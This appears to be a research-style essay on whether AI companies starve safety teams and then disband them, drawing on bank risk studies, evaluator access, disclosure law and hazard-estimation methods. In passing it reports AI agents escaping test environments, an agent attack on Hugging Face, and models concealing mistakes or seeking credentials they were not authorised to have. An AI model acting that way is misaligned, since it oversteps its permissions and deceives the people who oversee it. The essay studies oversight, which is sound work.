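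The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. This loss averaged 4.7 per cent a day. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), its tail risk the following year was 13.2 per cent lower, which would reduce the average daily loss to about 4.1 per cent. In a simpler comparison that didn't adjust for lasting differences between banks, tail risk was only 5.4 per cent lower.

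Banks with a higher index before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. At first they seemed to hold fewer of the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis too, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted more carefully for bank size.

None of this proves that strong risk management made the banks safer. Caution might lead a bank both to pay its risk officer well and to make safer loans. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture, but not the effect of changes in caution. After a scare, for example, a bank may promote its risk officer and cut its risks in the same year.

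Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with this by predicting each bank's index from how much similar-sized banks had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. The link with lower tail risk remained. They concluded that changes in risk appetite couldn't explain the whole result, but accepted that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) is a later study with a better test of cause and effect. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. The study compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it.

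CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) reports no reduction in risk from requiring banks to have risk committees or chief risk officers. Across 120 versions of the analysis, risk was significantly lower in 3 per cent, about what chance alone would produce, and significantly higher in 14 per cent. The other 83 per cent showed no significant effect. The result for chief risk officers is less secure because too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold for the comparison to work.

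The two studies are compatible, as Balasubramanyan and colleagues argue. They tested whether having the committee and the officer matters, while Ellul and Yerramilli's index also measured the officer's rank and pay and the committee's activity. Ellul and Yerramilli raised the possibility that banks appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors "without giving them any real powers". A bank that creates the post only because the law requires it seems especially likely to do that.

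For AI companies, this means that having a "head of safety" is weak evidence that a safety function has survived being moved into other teams. How much power the head has is more informative. But neither study compared central risk staff with embedded ones, so they don't show which arrangement is better. Tail risk also measures shareholders' losses, whereas a dangerous AI model could hurt many people who own no shares.

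### Schuett's proposals for AI companies

Schuett suggested in 2022 that AI companies should adopt the three lines of defense model of risk management. Research leads and product managers would manage the risks of what they build. A risk management team under a chief risk officer, along with legal and compliance staff, would support and challenge them. Internal auditors would check both groups' work for the board.

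He thought companies should generally not ask their technical safety, ethics or policy teams to do the challenging, because those teams rarely see risk management as their job. He also advised large technology companies to expand their existing risk teams instead of creating new ones for AI, because new teams could blur who was responsible.

A company could therefore follow Schuett's proposal without keeping a dedicated safety team, as long as it merged the team into a group that challenges product managers. However, as Schuett says, existing risk teams mostly deal with business risks such as lawsuits and damage to reputation. They may not know enough about AI to notice when a test is too easy.

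*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes auditors who could ask why a company had skipped a test and check whether laboratory results predict how a model behaves in use. They could sit in when the researchers who built a model discuss its test results, since those researchers may play down bad news without meaning to. They could also interview staff to find out whether people follow the company's safety framework or treat it as a formality. Employees could raise concerns with someone who doesn't report to management.

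He accepted that audits could delay launches, that executives often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both AI and auditing. The evidence that audits reduce risk is also limited. In one survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a bigger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but the audit may simply have made them feel safer.

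Audits may also fail to keep up with model releases. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite a 2024 estimate that a major model comes out about every 110 days. At that rate, a company would release about three models between yearly audits. They expect an audit of a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. An audit of who can raise an alarm or overrule a decision should stay valid for longer and cost less.

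That second type of audit is also the one that could show whether a merger has preserved a safety function. The European code requires signatories to make somebody responsible for giving the board assurance about how the company manages its most serious risks. But Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that the checks AI companies commission cover the companies' own governance.

### Six things to check after a merger

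Anyone checking a merger should start with what the old team did and what powers it had. OpenAI's preparedness team, for example, couldn't delay a launch by itself, so splitting it up couldn't have removed that power. A second check after a year also makes sense, because harm can take time to appear, as it did at NASA.

Each of the old team's duties needs a named owner. A company can meet this condition in name only by giving a duty to someone who already has a full-time job. For example, the head of the White House's merged directorate had to cover nuclear weapons as well as epidemics. Asking how many hours the owner spent on the duty last month would help expose such cases. A list of owners can also omit small jobs that only the old team knew about, such as retesting a model after an update.

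The work should also have its own budget line, for compute as well as staff. Otherwise its funding becomes part of a product budget and nobody can tell whether it has shrunk. But a budget line does little good if product managers borrow from it before every launch or charge ordinary debugging to it. The team's quarterly spending is better evidence than its allocation, provided that the definition of safety work stays the same.

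Safety staff should report to someone whom the company doesn't judge by launch dates. An organisation chart can mislead by showing a tester under the head of safety when a product manager assigns the tester's work and writes the annual review. Moving staff away from the launch team isn't enough, since the new manager may have other reasons to want good news, as critics feared when Google moved DeepMind's responsibility team into global affairs. Ellul and Yerramilli's index suggests two further checks: whether the head of safety is a senior executive, and how that person's pay compares with the chief executive's.

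Someone outside the launch team also needs the power to delay a release, as the Columbia accident investigators wanted for the shuttle. This power is only nominal if using it would end that person's career, or if the results arrive the night before launch and not replying counts as approval. If safety staff asked for a delay five times and managers refused each time without giving a reason, the staff probably don't have this power.

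Before each major release, one person should sign an assessment of the whole risk that adds up the separate risks and considers how they combine. A model that is fairly good at finding software flaws and fairly good at working alone for days may be more dangerous than separate assessments of those abilities would indicate. Four subject teams could each find their own risk acceptable and put their chapters into one document without assessing the combined risk.

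Finally, the company should keep publishing what the old team published, on the same schedule and with the same tests, so that readers can compare results from before and after the merger. It could appear to do this while replacing hard tests with easy ones, or while publishing weeks after a launch, as OpenAI did with Deep Research. Some changes are reasonable, because a test that every model passes is no longer useful and some findings are too dangerous to publish. When a company replaces a test, it could run both the old and new versions for one release and publish both results.

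## What can outsiders find out?

The company controls the records of a safety team's head count and share of compute. Outsiders can learn about these figures from someone who has seen the records, or from a document that a court or regulator makes the company produce.

### People who leave

Former staff know things nobody else is likely to reveal, such as how often management refused requests for chips. But they aren't a random sample of the team. Suppose five members of a 20-person team think it is underfunded. If four of them leave and only three of the other 15 do, 57 per cent of the leavers will call the team underfunded, compared with 25 per cent of the original team.

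This matters more for opinions than for facts. If a former employee reports that management refused eight requests in one quarter, colleagues can confirm or deny it. Leike's complaint about compute was partly a factual claim like this. Robinson's complaint about OpenAI's culture is harder to check.

Money can bias the sample in the other direction. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Altman denied knowing about this power, but Vox then published company documents that included it and had his signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their equity, and it released most of them from the ban on criticism.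 The silence of someone who left OpenAI before then is weak evidence that they were satisfied.

People still working at the laboratories have also raised concerns. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at the leading laboratories, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. But the signatures don't show whether the signers' own teams have enough compute.

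Outsiders can document job changes more easily than grievances. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* relied on a LinkedIn post in which Candela mentioned that he had changed jobs three weeks earlier. A LinkedIn profile can show that a team's leader left and roughly when, but rarely why.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Two of the three had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, one of the outside groups that examined the attack.

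Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. According to The Indian Express (2026), he said that nobody specified what he had done wrong or put anything in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

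According to Financial Express, Wang said OpenAI told her it had fired her because she accessed an executive's email inbox. She had received access for recruiting and later asked for it to be removed, but the IT department didn't do so. She then opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

OpenAI answered that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it keeps individual employment matters private. Most employers would say the same about privacy, often with good reason, but this leaves the most serious allegation without details that an outsider could check or the researchers could answer.

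Both accounts could be partly true, because someone could follow the norms in use in August and still break a written policy. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was developing its internal policies in real time during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also said they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by showing an independent reviewer which policy each person broke and whether it had dismissed other people for similar breaches.

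The dispute offers little evidence about budgets, because the three researchers complained about monitoring and openness rather than staff or compute. But if employees think they may be fired for talking to an evaluator, outsiders will learn less, even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. The researchers said their former colleagues were already afraid to speak.

### Court records and share offerings

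A lawsuit can force a company to hand over board minutes, messages between executives and records of who received which chips. It can also make executives explain under oath why they closed a team. Such evidence could show whether the underfunding was planned.

But a court only needs evidence on the claim before it. Musk's lawsuit was about OpenAI's charitable mission, and none of the trial testimony that journalists reported dealt with the company's compute pledge. A suit by shareholders who said a company had misled them about its safety spending would be much more likely to reveal the budget.

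Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it has to report its total research and development spending and the size of its workforce, but it doesn't have to give separate figures for a safety team. If it chose to give such a figure, investors could sue over a serious misstatement, so the figure would deserve more trust than one in a blog post. Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no such figure, and as of December 2026 no known prospectus or court filing states what a leading AI company spends on a safety team.

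Anthropic's voluntary figures on compute don't fill this gap, since no outsider is known to have audited them. Tom's Hardware made the same point about figures on how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes, which the company published in June 2026, days after filing to go public. A company about to sell shares wants to look both fast and careful, so it is hard to guess which way its safety figures would be biased.

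### Evaluators with inside access

METR had much more access to a company's internal information. It worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for its November 2026 assessment of how fast the company's AI development was accelerating, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It saw figures on head count and on training compute in many areas, along with internal surveys and test scores for unreleased models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

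METR then gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The terms allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

Readers can still see one central estimate, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on the company's own index of test scores (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They have less information for assessing METR's estimate that the use of AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, which METR itself calls very uncertain. According to Infobae, METR thinks the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

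Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. This is a good reason to hide a training method but a much weaker one to hide how many people work on safety, since that number would hardly help a rival build a better model.

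METR's report examined the pace of development and was not an audit of Anthropic's safety teams. But an auditor of safety funding would also mainly need head count and compute, and Anthropic has now shown that it can give both to outsiders. Publishing them may be harder. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute among the information that can be commercially sensitive, although the company had already published safety's share of one week's research compute.

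An evaluator can sometimes be useful without publishing confidential figures. METR compared the public and private versions of the risk report that Anthropic issued in August. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator with the same access could check a company's claim that a merged safety team had kept its resources, and report whether the claim was fair.

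The assessment also shows why insiders' reports may be unreliable. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into them and because one person working faster doesn't mean the whole company speeds up as much. Employees who guess how much a compute shortage has slowed their team could be wrong by a similar margin.

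An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may soften its findings to keep its access. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, but companies give it access and free use of their models. Its record is reassuring so far. In May, METR (2026) publicly found that an Anthropic risk report from February did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards.

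### What became of the promises to embed evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Both then sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published by CNA.

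Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

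OpenAI had tried something similar before the promise. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

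The terms have varied widely, even for one evaluator. The first row of the table covers a short METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

| METR's work | What it could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's August risk report, published in October | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
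| Pilot at OpenAI, July to August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | OpenAI could redact, and METR couldn't disclose the redactions |
| Assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, August to October | Extensive internal data, and interviews | Anthropic redacted heavily, and METR could disclose that it had |
| Embedded evaluation at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |

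The short review was published without redactions, although Anthropic had a veto, probably because it contained few secrets. Redactions removed most of the best evidence from the assessment with extensive access. Greater access therefore doesn't guarantee that the public will learn more, and a reviewer's right to dispute redactions may help readers more than a few extra weeks of access.

OpenAI continued with outside evaluation after firing the researchers, who had feared it would use their dismissal as an excuse to abandon it. The company announced its embedded assessors in November, but critics found that the assessors had limited access to staff and internal messages. At both companies, management also chooses the evaluators. A company that wanted to avoid questions about its safety budget could pick evaluators who only test models.

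### Scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades companies. For the 2025 editions, the institute collected public documents and sent the companies a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts graded the companies on this material.

This is a sensible way to compare published policies, but for work inside a company, the graders depend largely on what the company chooses to reveal. A company that admits to closing a team may get a worse grade than one that does so quietly. A company can also improve its grade by publishing more about the same amount of safety work. Better disclosure is welcome, but a higher grade shouldn't count as evidence that the safety budget has grown.

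### What the law makes companies reveal

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the internal governance that puts it into practice. It doesn't require them to disclose the number of safety staff, the safety budget or the closure of a team. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. If the framework assigns a duty to a named team, closing that team might well count as a material change, but if it names only a committee, the developer could close any team below it without telling the public.

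SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. This gives companies a reason to word denials carefully, but it does not require them to comment on a reorganisation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly concentrates on safety frameworks and incidents rather than staff or money. The European code does require signatories to allocate enough people and compute to managing risk. But they send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, and have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office may therefore learn that a team is underfunded long before the public does.

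Employees have more protection than they did in 2024. SB 53 bars retaliation against staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Under the European code, signatories should not retaliate against workers who report serious risks to the authorities. The RAISE Act doesn't seem to add protections, which leaves New York employees with the state's general whistleblower law.

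These rules fit complaints about underfunding poorly. A researcher who reports that her team received half the compute it asked for would probably have to explain how the shortage creates a specific danger, and the shortage itself may prevent her from doing so. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but it doesn't mention reports to journalists or to evaluators such as METR. An employee who goes to them has to rely on other laws, or on the company having made talking to them part of the job.

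## What evidence separates a starved team from one no longer needed?

A safety team that reports few hazards may have tested a safe model, or it may have missed most of what was wrong with a dangerous one. On average,

hazards found = hazards present × detection rate

A team that finds 10 per cent of a model's 40 serious hazards reports four, and so does a team that finds half of a model's eight. An executive who sees only that number can't tell whether the team needs more people or has little left to do.

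Chance makes almost no difference here. If the team is equally likely to find each hazard, it would report exactly four about 21 per cent of the time with the dangerous model and about 27 per cent with the safe one.

A team may find fewer hazards from one year to the next because there are fewer hazards or because it detects a smaller share of them. If its finds fall from ten to four, the number of hazards may have fallen by 60 per cent with the detection rate unchanged, or it may have doubled while the detection rate fell to a fifth of its old level.

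### What a second search adds

If another group searches the same model, it becomes possible to estimate both the number of hazards and the team's detection rate. The method is called capture-recapture and comes from counting animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back, then checks how many fish in a later catch have marks. Software engineers use the same idea to estimate how many defects remain in a document and whether they can stop inspecting it, as *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) explains. The formula is

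hazards present ≈ (first count × second count) ÷ hazards on both lists

| | Many hazards, poor detection | Few hazards, better detection |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team finds | 4 | 4 |
| Outside group finds | 20 | 4 |
| On both lists | 2 | 2 |
| Internal team's estimated detection rate | 2 of 20, or 10% | 2 of 4, or 50% |
| Estimated hazards present | 40 | 8 |
| Estimated hazards that nobody has found | 18 | 2 |

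The outside group's list serves as a sample of all the hazards. If the internal team had found only two of the 20 hazards on that list, it has probably found about a tenth of them overall. Since it found four in total, there would be about 40 hazards.

These estimates are rough when the overlap is small. The estimate of 40 would fall to 27 with three shared hazards instead of two, and rise to 80 with one. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population*, which used the method in seven Cambodian cities, had the same problem with single-digit overlaps.

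*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes a way to separate the defect rate from the detection rate even when nobody has recorded which hazards both groups found, but it needs inspection results from several items. An AI company could try this with its last few models. The result would be doubtful if each model was much more capable than the one before.

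### Why the estimate can be wrong for AI

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists four conditions for using capture-recapture: the two searches are independent, items found by both can be matched, every item is equally easy to find, and nothing enters or leaves the population between searches. None of these conditions fully holds for AI hazards.

The worst problem is probably that some hazards are harder to find than others. Some AI failures emerge only in rare or critical situations, and it is often unclear how to find them, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025). Suppose a model has eight obvious hazards, of which each search finds half, and 32 rare ones that neither search finds. The two searches could easily find four hazards each, with two in common, which gives an estimate of eight when the true number is 40. This error makes a dangerous model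 look safe, so a low estimate needs a lot of checking before a company closes a team because of it.

*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) compares versions of the method that account for differences in how hard bugs are to find and how skilled testers are. These versions should help with hazards that are hard to find, but much less with hazards that none of the tests could trigger.

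If the outside testers start from the internal team's notes, the two searches aren't independent. The testers will find many of the same hazards, and the large overlap will make the estimate too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes this problem in disease records, where the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often the people who also report it elsewhere. If the testers deliberately look where the internal team didn't, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high.

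Matching testers' findings is difficult. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that researchers don't agree on the scope of this kind of testing or how to assess it. Two testers who get a model to write malware in different ways may have found one hazard or two. If they have two hazards in common and someone mistakenly counts one of those as two separate hazards, the estimate doubles.

Companies also fix hazards and change their models. If engineers patch the four hazards on the internal team's list before the outsiders start, the two lists won't overlap and the formula can't produce an estimate. Both groups should therefore test the same frozen version.

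According to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, two searches aren't enough to test directly whether the searches were independent or whether every item was equally easy to find. More searches help, and the French review of disease records recommends at least three sources. The 2014 software study gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate.

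Another clue is how many hazards turned up only once. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the example of Shakespeare, whose known works contain 31,534 different words. He used 14,376 of them only once, which statisticians found consistent with his knowing at least 35,000 more. If several groups test a model and most of the hazards they find are on only one group's list, there are probably many that nobody has found.

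OpenAI's embedded assessors could provide some of these extra searches. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can see OpenAI's monitoring systems and talk to its researchers, which improves their work but makes their findings less independent. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which would shift an estimate in the opposite direction.

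Redactions could also make the calculation unreliable. METR said OpenAI had redacted some findings from an earlier pilot, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Apollo has better terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply for being unfavourable, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI could avoid most of this problem by publishing how many hazards its own staff found, how many the assessors found and how many both found, without describing any of them.

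### Seven tests of why a team closed

Capture-recapture can show that hazards remain, but not why a company closed the team that looked for them. The table lists the evidence we would expect if a company starved a team of resources and then closed it for failing, alongside the evidence we would expect under the rival explanations.

| Test | Underfund-and-retire pattern | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
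| What came first? | Resources fall short, then results get worse | Failure despite adequate means: results are poor while resources are adequate. A fall in need: hazards shrink, then the budget does |
| Did management refuse requests? | Yes, for things the task required | A fall in need: the team asks for less |
| Did an independent measure of need fall? | No | A fall in need: yes. The others predict nothing either way |
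| Was there a closing criterion? | No, or the team closed before meeting it | A fall in need: ideally yes, and someone checked it |
| Did comparable teams lose as much? | No | Company-wide cuts: yes |
| Where did the duties go? | Nowhere, or to people with no time for them | The work moved: to named people with time and a budget |
| Did the company rebuild after an incident? | Often, because the need was still there | A fall in need: no serious incident follows |

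A team that management has repeatedly turned down may stop asking for resources, and the drop in requests then looks like a drop in need. An investigator should ask what the team wanted as well as what it formally requested.

If a company never stated a criterion for closing a safety team, that is weak evidence that the team was starved, because few companies seem to state one for any team. The evidence is much stronger if the company stated a criterion and plainly hadn't met it.

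If a company rebuilds its safety team after an incident, that shows the need persisted, or at least that the company now thinks it did. It doesn't show that the old team was underfunded or would have prevented the incident. The company might also have rebuilt the team mainly to satisfy regulators.

None of these tests can establish that a team was closed for poor performance. That would require a review, a message or testimony from the people who made the decision.

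### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule is a way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind:

P(explanation | evidence) = P(explanation) × P(evidence | explanation) ÷ P(evidence)

P(evidence) is the overall chance of seeing the evidence, taking all the explanations together.

Suppose a company has closed a safety team. Before looking at the details, an investigator assigns a 25 per cent chance to the underfund-and-retire pattern, 25 per cent to a reduced need for the team, and 50 per cent to all other reasons. The numbers in this example are invented. The investigator then learns three things in turn.

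| Evidence | Chance of seeing it under the pattern | Under a fall in need | Under other reasons | Probability of the pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management refused most of the team's requests | 80% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Outside testers found as many serious hazards as a year earlier | 90% | 10% | 70% | 55% |
| An internal review gave the team's poor results as the reason for closing it | 50% | 5% | 10% | 86% |

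The refused requests give 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for the pattern, 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 for a fall in need and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for other reasons. These add up to 0.5, so the pattern's share is 40 per cent.

The outside tests reduce the chance of a fall in need to about 3 per cent, but the chance of other reasons is still about 42 per cent. Showing that the hazards remained therefore mostly rules out one rival explanation. The internal review separates the pattern from the other explanations much better, though not completely, because a team that failed despite adequate resources could get the same review.

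Hearing nothing about such a review is much weaker evidence. Suppose a company that closed a team for poor results would keep the review secret nine times in ten. If no review comes to light, the pattern's probability falls only from 55 to about 52 per cent.

An investigator can easily count the same fact several times. Suppose that after the refusals, the team's head complains publicly about compute and several researchers resign. If the investigator treats both events as new evidence, each twice as likely under the pattern as under anything else, the probability of the pattern rises from 40 to 73 per cent. But the refusals probably caused both events. Once the investigator knows that management refused the requests, a complaint is likely whatever reason the company later had for closing the team. If each event has a 90 per cent chance under the pattern and an 80 per cent chance otherwise,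 the probability rises only to 46 per cent.

Jan Leike's posts and the half-dozen sources who spoke to Fortune (2024) support one another's claims that the Superalignment team was short of compute, but they aren't seven separate reasons to think the shortage led OpenAI to close the team.

### Did the need fall?

Evidence from 2026 strongly suggests that the work OpenAI's teams did was still needed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described model capabilities as "rapidly accelerating". The company had paused some internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. An AI company has a commercial reason to call its models powerful, but holding one back costs it money, so this is fairly credible evidence that OpenAI thinks the hazard is real.

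California sued OpenAI the same month over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also says that OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit singles the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. That may be a good objection to being singled out, but in making it the company accepts that the hazard exists.

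The figure of 80 doesn't show how fast the hazard is growing. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, so it should catch more incidents than before even if the models behave no worse. An incident count depends on the detection rate, as does a team's list of hazards.

Public evidence also depends on how much a company discloses. In September OpenAI revealed six previously unreported incidents from the preceding six months, including some in which models concealed mistakes or sought credentials they weren't authorised to have, according to Scripps News. Six divided by 80 isn't a reliable disclosure rate for OpenAI, because the two numbers may cover different kinds of event and different periods. But AI companies have often disclosed agents' escapes weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers found them, according to Reuters' *California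 takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Few public reports in the spring therefore didn't mean that OpenAI needed less safety work.

These incidents don't help much in judging whether the other two teams were still needed, because evidence of need has to relate to a team's own task. An agent breaking out of a test environment has no bearing on whether Twitter's timeline treated politicians fairly or whether an image tool copied living artists.

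### The four cases

| Test | Superalignment | Preparedness | Microsoft's Ethics and Society | Twitter's machine-learning ethics team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What came first? | The compute shortage | Less testing time in 2025, reportedly | The staff cut, five months before closure | Everything happened in about a week |
| Refused requests | Routine | None reported | An appeal against the staff cut | None reported |
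| Independent measure of need | None in 2024, but OpenAI's own forecast hadn't changed | Rising | Rising for product testing | None |
| Closing criterion | A problem to solve within four years | None known | None known | None known |
| Comparable teams | Unknown | Other specialist teams also merged | Other responsible AI staff grew | Trust and safety at first lost about 15% |
| Duties | The wider research arm | A leader for each subject | Product teams | No known owner |
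| Rebuilt after an incident | No known successor | New reviews and monitoring | No known successor | No known successor |
| Poor performance given as the reason | No | No | No | No |

No company has publicly given poor performance as its reason in any of these cases, and no known document or testimony gives it either. Managers might well hide such a judgement, but so far there is no direct evidence for the last step of the pattern, where the company retires the underfunded team for performing poorly.

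California's lawsuit could change that for OpenAI. The state alleges that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and that the company broke its own internal policies, so the state's lawyers have more reason than Elon Musk's did to ask who did the safety work and with what resources. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI has so far answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state.

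Superalignment was very probably underfunded. It was clearly still needed, since OpenAI closed it less than a year into a four-year plan. The evidence lacks a comparison with how often OpenAI refused other teams' requests.

The team's results were probably not why OpenAI closed it. The company's stated reason was that the researchers should work within its wider research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that argument seriously but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Underfunding may still have contributed to the closure by helping to drive Leike out, but that is a different route from the one in the pattern.

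The preparedness team is the clearest case of a team that was still needed as much as before, whether or not OpenAI really disbanded it. The reorganisation came within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. The evidence that the team was underfunded is much weaker than for Superalignment, because the reported cut in testing time is disputed and dates from more than a year earlier.

OpenAI has also put more into safety since July. It called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was "investing significantly more" to intervene faster when models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This suggests OpenAI now thinks its earlier spending was too low, though that spending may not have looked too low before the attack. It has added safety reviews at each stage of development, and it now regularly has its strongest models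 try to break out of its test environments so that staff can find the weak points.

OpenAI most likely moved the work because it wanted a simpler organisation with safety closer to research. The timing is also somewhat consistent with the pattern. The Next Web writes that the team both assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, so an executive could have blamed it for the escape. A message blaming the team would make the pattern much more likely. But other teams may have built and monitored the environment that the models escaped from, and nobody is known to have blamed the preparedness team.

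Members of Microsoft's Ethics and Society team said it was short of people for its last five months, but a smaller team might have been reasonable if product teams really took over its work. Officially, the work did move to them, and company-wide layoffs then eliminated the rest of the team.

Microsoft's overall need for safety work was growing. Since 2018, the company has had a separate AI Red Team that attacks its own products to find weaknesses. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the number of products and kinds of failure the team had to test grew so much that fully manual testing became impractical, and the team built a tool called PyRIT to automate part of the work. Microsoft was evidently willing to expand some safety functions while it closed Ethics and Society. However, attacking finished products can't replace advising designers before the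 products are built, so the red team's growth doesn't show that Ethics and Society's work continued.

Twitter's team doesn't fit the pattern, because Musk closed it too soon after buying the company to have starved it first. The closure was mostly due to company-wide cuts, and there is no sign that anyone checked whether the team was still needed. Twitter had mostly dealt with the bias in its photo cropping, but perhaps not with the political bias in its timeline.

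In all four cases, then, the fall-in-need explanation has little behind it, and Superalignment is the only one with strong evidence of refused resources.

### Which closures people hear about

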